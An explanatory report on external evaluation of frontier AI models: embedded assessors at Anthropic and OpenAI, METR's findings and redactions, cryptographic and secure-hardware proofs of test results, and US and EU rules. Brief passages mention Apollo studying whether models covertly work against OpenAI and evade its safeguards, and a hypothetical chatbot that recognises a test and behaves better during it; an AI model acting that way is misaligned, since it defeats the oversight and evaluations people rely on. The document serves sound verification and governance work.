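Until recently, outside testers usually had little access to models and little control over what the public learned. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these testers often received limited model access, limited information and little time. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say over which outside results went into its system cards. Testers could publish freely about a released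 model but needed approval to publish findings from before its release.

Testing just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before selling them. The point about timing holds even though Apollo Research does this kind of work and benefits if companies accept the argument.

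In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six team members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

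OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research is to investigate whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR is to search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular type, and Goodfire is to study the inner workings of models during training. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it can ask assessors to delay publication.

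| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access to internal tools for risk assessments | Agreed questions, with the models, code, data and staff that each one requires |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did and whether this affected important evidence | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
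| Delay | METR published a major assessment three weeks after Anthropic announced the access | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, within limits |

Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

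Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers. The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because Anthropic's most generous terms apply only to METR. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

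### What readers learned from METR's reports

METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems that speed up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing.

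A later case shows what a reviewer can add by seeing the private version of a report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private best estimate was just below 2, and it thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure but left readers with a different impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

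METR's own investigation of the speed-up was harder for outsiders to check. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

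A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up rival developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Some outside assessments withhold less. In spring 2026 METR examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. How much is kept secret apparently depends on the question, and the speed of a company's research is among its most valuable secrets.

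### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a thorough outside audit from a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust.

- **AAL-1** was the best current practice in January 2026, when they published the proposal. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for leading AI models in general.
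- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would allow auditors to rule out deception by the company on any significant matter, which is also not yet feasible.

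METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though no independent body has graded it. Neither of the two feasible levels can rule out determined fraud. A company could deceive an honest auditor by keeping a second set of records, just as consistent forgeries passed the automatic check in Dong's experiment.

The levels describe the audit at the time the auditor finishes it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so they want each report to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce and could gain work from a larger market for audits, but these organisations are also the best placed to know what access an auditor needs.

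### Is access evidence?

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common criticism in its title. Readers learn nothing about a model's safety from an announcement that six assessors have company laptops. The assessors also have to ask a good question, test it competently and report the answer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

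An assessor's verdict can still be evidence, even if readers never see the records behind it. Its strength depends on how often the assessor would approve a false claim. Suppose a reader gives a developer's claim even odds of being true, and an assessor approves 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If the assessor approves this claim, the chance that it is true rises to:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%

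A lenient assessor with the same access might approve 80% of false claims. Its approval would raise the chance to only:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

Assessors with access can achieve a low error rate, but readers do not know whether the current ones do. METR has criticized Anthropic, which is some evidence that METR does not approve everything. A stronger test would be to give assessors records with planted faults and count how many they find. Brundage and colleagues also propose an official body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, as the United States has for the auditors of public companies.

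Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists form their own views and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly assessor. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not publish its prompts or code, so outsiders could examine its reasoning but not re-run its analysis.

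### An assessor's word in place of a re-run

A trusted assessor can recompute a figure or re-run a test in private. Only a few people can then reproduce the result, and everyone else has to trust them. The public must also trust the firm, because it supplies the records and decides what to redact.

Shifting some trust from the firm to an assessor helps if the assessor has less to gain from a good result. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, doubts that current rules ensure this. He examines the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a body for organisations that test AI. By his account, its check on employment misses recent jobs at the company under review and pending job offers, and its donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An assessor may also soften a report for fear of losing future access.

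His examples are gaps in the rules, and his corrupted assessor is fictional, so neither shows that anyone has changed a finding. METR's published criticism counts against the suspicion in its case. But readers can't see what an assessor chose to leave out, so critical reports can't fully answer the worry about future access. A firm would have less leverage over the assessor if someone else chose the assessor and guaranteed access for a fixed term.

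Using several assessors also helps. An open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls on companies to admit more than one organisation and let them report where their conclusions differ. If two assessors each miss one fault in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But their mistakes are not independent if both rely on the same files from the company, and a well-made forgery could deceive them both. To guard against that, assessors need proof of which system produced the files, and secure hardware may be able to provide it.

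## Can a test result be proved while the model stays secret?

A developer can prove which model produced a test score without showing anyone the model. It can use secure hardware, which is fast but requires trust in the hardware's maker, or a mathematical proof, which is much slower. Either method can expose a developer that tests one model and releases another.

### Hashes, enclaves and attestation

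A developer can identify a secret model by publishing its *hash*, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing even one of the model's billions of weights gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the model or build a second model with the same hash. The model therefore stays secret, but the developer can't later pass off a different model as the original.

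A hash hides a file only if the file's contents are hard to guess. If an employer published the hash of one applicant's row of data, a stranger could hash every plausible row until one matched. Adding a long random number to the row before hashing it prevents this.

A hash alone doesn't show how a model performed, since a developer could print an invented score next to the hash of a real model. Secure hardware can link the score to the hash. A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an isolated part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside.

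The hardware also hashes the software that starts in the enclave. It can then use a secret key that never leaves the chip to sign a statement, called an *attestation*, containing that hash and any data the software adds. A reader can check the attestation by verifying the signature with the hardware maker's public key and comparing the hash with that of software they or someone they trust has inspected.

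### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, show how to run a secret test on a secret model when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The auditor first agrees the test code and data with a regulator. The audit then has five steps:

1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect. It creates a public key for locking files and a private key for unlocking them, and issues an attestation that covers the software and the public key.
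2. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it. The auditor does the same with the test.
3. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a walled-off area, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the rest of the process.
4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, and signs an attestation that ties both hashes to one overall score.
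5. The enclave posts the score and the attestation to a public log, then shuts down.

The signed data must include the score, or someone could print a different score beside a genuine attestation. The paper's text includes the score, but the signing step in its pseudocode lists only the two hashes. Anyone building the system from the pseudocode should add the score to the signed data.

Users can then confirm that the audited model is the one answering them. A new enclave downloads the audit's attestation from the log and includes it in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited model's. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply with an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. If the reply is harmful, the user can show a regulator this attestation as evidence that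 the audit missed something.

This also helps to keep hidden tests hidden, because the developer never receives the questions and sees only the overall score.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a graphics processor. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. They compressed the model's weights to four bits each so that it would fit into the enclave's memory.

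| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor with the same number of cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

If a chatbot's replies to 500 harmful requests averaged 200 tokens, the test would produce 100,000 tokens. Generating them would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics processor.

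At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor (5.80 / 0.12). The paper gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave (2.61 / 0.12).

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. The price roughly doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining gap comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor.

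Compression causes a different problem, because the audit covers the compressed model but the developer may want to sell the full one. The design lets an enclave compress a model and attest that the small version came from the large one, so that the developer can cite the audit when releasing the full model. But this attestation does not show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, and the uncompressed model, run on the graphics processor, answered 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once. The rates of toxic replies were much closer, at 12 and 13 out of 500.

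### Secure graphics processors

Newer hardware has removed most of the extra cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected a secure graphics processor to cost about five times as much as an ordinary one, and wrote that secure mode did not work across several processors. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without secure mode on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 processors. With well-configured software, secure mode reduced speed by about 1–3%. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four processors and 3% slower on eight.

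Secure mode barely slows the calculations. The delay comes from encrypting commands and data that move between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found data transfer to be an important source of delay.

The loss of speed was 30–40% with standard software, or for jobs with long prompts and short replies. Some refusal tests are like this, because jailbreak prompts can be long and refusals are often short. Still, a 40% loss would raise a price of $0.12 only to $0.20. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They measured running speed but not start-up time, and did not test whether the protection works.

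*Cove*, a 2026 framework, provides attested steps that developers and auditors can combine and reuse instead of designing a new protocol for every kind of audit. For example, they can test a secret model on secret data and later show that a model with the attested ability produced a reply. Its creators released the code and ran a confidential benchmark from start to finish on Intel's secure hardware.

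AI companies have started to try similar methods. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties could inspect each other's code before running it on private data from several organisations. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out a design in which a model's weights become readable only inside the attested software, and a separate authority controls the release of the decryption key.

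All these systems require trust in the hardware's maker, and researchers have found weaknesses in secure hardware before. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* names the difficulty of auditing the hardware as the biggest problem. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model.

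### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. For an AI test, the calculation produces the model's answer to each item, and the secret numbers are the model's weights.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three main parts of such a proof. The first is a *commitment*, a short code, like a hash, that fixes the weights before the proof begins. Unlike a plain hash, it also lets the developer prove facts about the weights without publishing them.

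The second part, *sumcheck*, lets the checker verify the enormous sums that make up most of a language model's computation without adding up the terms. In each round, the checker picks a random number and the developer answers with a short formula that must fit its previous answer. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

A developer that starts with a false total has to send a false formula in at least one round. If the formulas contain no power higher than a square, a false one can agree with the true one at no more than two points. If the checker picks a point at random from two billion numbers, the chance of missing the false formula is at most one in a billion per round, or about one in 50 million over 20 rounds. Real systems reduce the risk much further by choosing from a far larger range.

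The third part covers steps that are awkward to write as sums and products. For each such step, the developer proves that the input and output appear as a pair in a published table of correct pairs.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to AI test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. For each test item, the developer publishes the model's output, a proof and the hash of the weights. Readers check that the proofs are valid and the hashes match, then calculate the score themselves.

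The method was practical only for small models. One proof took 2.9 seconds for a *random forest*, a simple model that combines many decision trees. At that rate, proving 200 decisions by a hiring tool of that size would take about ten minutes. But a toy language model with 250,000 parameters needed a separate proof for every token, and each proof took 2,781 seconds. Proving 100,000 tokens one after another would have taken nearly nine years.

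South and colleagues also describe a choice about how much to reveal. If the developer publishes every output with its proof, outsiders can calculate measures it did not report, such as accuracy for each group. If it proves only the overall score, the individual outputs stay private, but outsiders can't look for problems that the overall score doesn't show.

### What proving costs now

Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for quick, approximate arithmetic, while a proof needs exact arithmetic on larger numbers. Xia and colleagues add that the developer must account for every intermediate value, which can take far more memory than the model itself.

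Even so, proofs now take much less computation than they used to. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters. In October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presented a system designed specifically for audits. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented another system and compared it with FlashProve.

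| System | Parameters in the model | Reported proving time | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

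The comparison is rough because the systems used different hardware and security settings, and because FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Proving still adds a large overhead relative to ordinary use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

At FlashProve's reported speed, proving 500 requests that each filled a 1,024-token window would take about 77 minutes on one graphics processor. But by default, a proof checks only one token, the model's most likely token after the text in the window. This is enough for a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers, but not for a refusal test, where the scorer must read the whole reply. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard.

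Solberg adds that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a complete one. That matters for refusal tests, because a chatbot that apologises and then helps would appear to refuse if the record ended after the apology. Solberg has a competing system and so a reason to stress this gap, but an auditor should still ask for proof of where each reply ended.

Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops and the random choice of each token. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so 500 of that length would cost $32. But each proof reveals a little about the model's inner values, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models that anyone can download. Outsiders can already re-run tests on those, so its main use is to check that a company hosting such a model really runs it.

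Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version gives exactly the same answer every time because it avoids the rounding differences that make ordinary re-runs vary. But its output can differ from the original model's. In Solberg's test of one model, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. On two other models, the whole-number version scored within 1.6 points of the original on a knowledge benchmark. The proof applies to users' conversations only if the developer also serves them the whole-number version.

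zkLLMPoT adds a useful order of events. The auditor first decides how to score the model, the developer then commits to the weights, and only after that does the auditor choose the test items. The developer therefore can't train the model on those items before the test. It does see them during the test, however, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. The design can also prove the gap between a model's results for two groups. Its safety measures rely on the probabilities the model gives to particular words, which may not match how people would judge a full reply.

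Spot checks take much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes having the developer reveal the values and weights along one path through the network, which takes about 12 milliseconds to check. The guarantee is weaker because it depends on the assumption that different models' internal values are distinguishable. The developer also has to reveal a small part of the model.

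### Is the tested model the one people use?

If Meta had published the hash of the model behind its Chatbot Arena score, anyone who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick could have hashed their copy and seen that it was a different model.

Users cannot hash a model that stays on the developer's servers. South and colleagues propose letting them challenge the provider to prove that a particular reply came from the tested model. The provider answers at once and proves later, so the user doesn't have to wait. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of replies. If users challenge 100 replies at random, the chance that at least one comes from the cheaper model is:

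1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If the provider used the cheaper model for only 1% of replies, the chance would be 63%. Random challenges also reduce the work of proving. At FlashProve's overhead, proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing it, so proving one reply in 100 would add 70–95% to the total.

Any update to the weights changes their hash, so a developer that updates its chatbot's weights every week would need a new audit each time or would have to admit that the score belongs to an older version. The hash also doesn't cover the filters or standing instructions, which can change how often a chatbot refuses. In an enclave, an attestation can cover these if they are part of the software inside. Readers would then need to check that the audit and the public service used the same filters and instructions, just as they would need an attestation to know that X runs the code it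 published.

A model can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. A chatbot that recognises a test and behaves better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did, would still pass a hash check.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof establishes that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was a good one. South and colleagues write that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the test is secret, the public sees only its hash and has to rely on the auditor and the regulator to judge its quality. If a scoring program counted blank replies as refusals, for example, the score would be wrong but the attestation would still be valid.

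A proof also does not show that the data were real. A hiring vendor could make up 200 applicants, run its real tool on them in an enclave and obtain a valid attestation for an impact ratio of 0.9. Someone would have to check the applicants against the employer's records to discover the fabrication. The hash would help with that check by preventing the vendor from swapping the invented file for a better one after a regulator asked to see it.

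A proof also does not show whether the vendor discarded other runs. A vendor could test its tool on ten samples, get a valid proof for each, and publish only the best result. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave posts its own results to the log, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. But whoever controls the computer could switch it off before the enclave posts anything, so the vendor would still need to register the test in advance, along with the hashes of its model and scoring code.

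## What do current laws and commitments require?

Registering tests, releasing records and proving results all burden a firm, and the firms with the worst results have the least reason to do so voluntarily. Several laws now require AI developers to test their models or report on the risks, but the main ones don't make it possible for the public to repeat a test.

### Three kinds of duty

Under a *disclosure duty*, the developer whose chatbot refused 450 of 500 harmful requests would have to publish the 90% refusal rate. Readers could hold the developer to that figure later, but they could not check it.

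An *evidence duty* would require the developer to keep the requests, replies, settings and scoring code, and to give them to a regulator or auditor on request. The regulator or auditor could then recompute the score, but everyone else would have to trust their result.

A *public repetition duty* would require the developer to release the audit package and give outsiders access to the same version of the chatbot. Anyone with the skill and money could then re-run the test.

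A law can require companies to document test results, publish them, or release the underlying records without requiring all three. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to disclose impact ratios but not the records behind them. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document test results for regulators but generally doesn't require them to publish those results.

| Instrument and status | Must tests be run? | Must results be published? | Must evidence be kept or handed over? | Who may repeat the test? | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
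|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models (in force) | Yes, including adversarial tests | No general duty | Yes, to authorities on request | The Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for misleading answers to the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, for signatories | Summaries, where needed to manage a risk | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | None of its own, but the Act still applies |
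| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring tools (from December 2, 2027) | Yes | Accuracy figures, for the firms that use the tool | Yes, including test logs | National authorities | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for misleading answers to authorities |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Yes, but the developer designs them | Yes, in summary | Only the unredacted text of redacted documents, for five years | No one gains a right to | $1 million |
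| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Yes, but the developer designs them | Yes, in summary | Only the unredacted text of redacted documents, for five years | No one gains a right to | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028) | Yes, but the developer designs them | Yes, in summary, with a redacted audit report | As in New York, plus access for a yearly auditor | The auditor, if the developer's security rules allow it | $1 million, then $3 million |

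### What the EU requires of model developers

The strictest EU rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing (red teaming).

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which shows the law as amended to July 27, 2026, requires developers to keep an up-to-date record of how they tested a model and what they found. They must give this record to the AI Office or national authorities on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. The article also lets the Commission set measurement methods that make documentation "comparable and verifiable", but it specifically mentions the entries on computing resources and energy use, not those on safety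 scores.

From August 2, 2026, the Commission can enforce these duties by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That access lets it run its own tests on a developer's model, which no US state law in the table allows a regulator to do. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance site.

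Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Those that do not follow it must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

The Code's appendix on evaluation treats reproducibility as part of scientific rigour. A sample safety framework by METR (2025), which draws on the Code, lists reproducibility, internal validity and external validity as standards that a developer's evaluations should meet. The reproducibility standard applies to how the developer works and gives the public no right to the materials.

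Outside evaluators get more access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the appendix requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or the signatories cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should have adequate access, which can include the model's internal numerical values, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. SecureBio needed such a version to find the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

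The Code also commits signatories to sending the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. If a scoring program had misjudged 8% of the replies, five random samples would include a mistake only about a third of the time (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%).

### What the EU has postponed for hiring tools

Hiring software falls under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, delayed them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July.

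The high-risk rules, as adopted in 2024, require more evidence than any of the US state laws. A vendor must test its system against metrics and thresholds it defined in advance, and its technical file must contain test logs and dated, signed test reports. National authorities can demand the file. Defining the metrics and thresholds in advance resembles registration, except that the vendor keeps the plan private and could write it after a trial run. An authority that suspected this could compare the plan's date with the dates in the logs, but a dishonest vendor could falsify both.

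European job applicants will not benefit from any of this until December 2027. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but neither specifies a bias test.

### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws cover developers of the largest models and focus on catastrophic risk, so none of them covers biased hiring. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve expert-level help with weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

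A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses these risks, follow it, and publish a summary of the results when it releases a model. The developer writes the framework, so it largely decides which tests to run. The summary can be part of a system card, so a report like those OpenAI and Anthropic already publish may be enough.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details. In New York, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the redacted text for five years. This retention rule covers only redacted text, so a developer that published only a summary and redacted nothing could delete the chatbot's 500 replies the next day.

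New York's RAISE Act, as first enacted, went further. It would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The amending bill for the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that follows California's approach of frameworks and summaries. The new text drops the requirement to record tests in repeatable detail, although even that requirement would not have given the public access to the records.

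Illinois adds a yearly outside audit under a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a shift from transparency to verification.

The Illinois audit is closer to a process review than a technical audit. From January 1, 2028, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of published documents, and could ask for test logs. The law does not require the auditor to recompute any scores, and a developer can pass by faithfully following a framework full of easy tests.

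The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't copy 500 replies would have to rescore them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Even the attorney general has the right to request only a redacted version.

Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could help outsiders more than the audit does. If developers used a common format, researchers could compare hundreds of summaries without copying figures by hand, which Gerchick and colleagues had to do with hiring audits. But the law does not require a common format, and a machine-readable summary still lacks the raw outputs.

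### What a false statement could cost

All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake like OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench test would therefore probably not be punishable there, even if it concerned a catastrophic risk.

The rule does not cover most of the claims a chatbot user might care about. Forging a refusal rate for questions about bioweapons could break it, but forging one for questions about ordinary crimes probably would not, unless the developer used the figure to describe how well it follows its own framework. Laws against fraud and deceptive advertising may cover the claims the rule leaves out.

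The fines are also small relative to these companies' revenue. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists New York's maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same as in Illinois. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of their revenue. If a false claim brought in $2 million, a $1 million fine alone would not deter it even if detection were certain. A $3 million fine alone would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded 67%.

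For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €300 million. At that fine, a false answer that earned the company €2 million would lose money on average if the chance of detection were above 0.7%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and companies also fear lost customers and lawsuits, so these figures only show how much the laws differ as deterrents. However, the EU fine for misleading statements covers what a developer tells the authorities, not its advertising.

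The US laws are weaker on detecting false scores. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the attorney general can enforce them and private citizens cannot sue. Unless developers must keep raw outputs, an attorney general who suspects a false score may find that the evidence no longer exists.

### Rules for the auditors

California passed two further laws about auditors in September 2026. One, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also have suspension procedures that take account of poor documentation or misrepresentations in an organisation's audit reports. An auditor that kept no usable records could therefore lose its designation, so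 auditors have a reason to keep an audit package, although that term does not appear in the law.

The law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under the recognised standards gives the developer some legal benefit because it counts as relevant evidence, but it does not settle the case.

From January 1, 2029, the companion law will allow only registered auditors to sell audits of compliance with state AI law and let members of the public report misconduct by them, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of licensing auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

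### Federal commitments and bills

The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to carry it out by forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

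On the five questions in the table, the reported terms provide for outside scrutiny but not for publishing results or releasing records. Because the accord is voluntary, it carries no fine. Anthropic and OpenAI already have assessors working inside the company, so the new auditors may add little there unless they have a different task.

Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described the three main proposals on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

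- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions.

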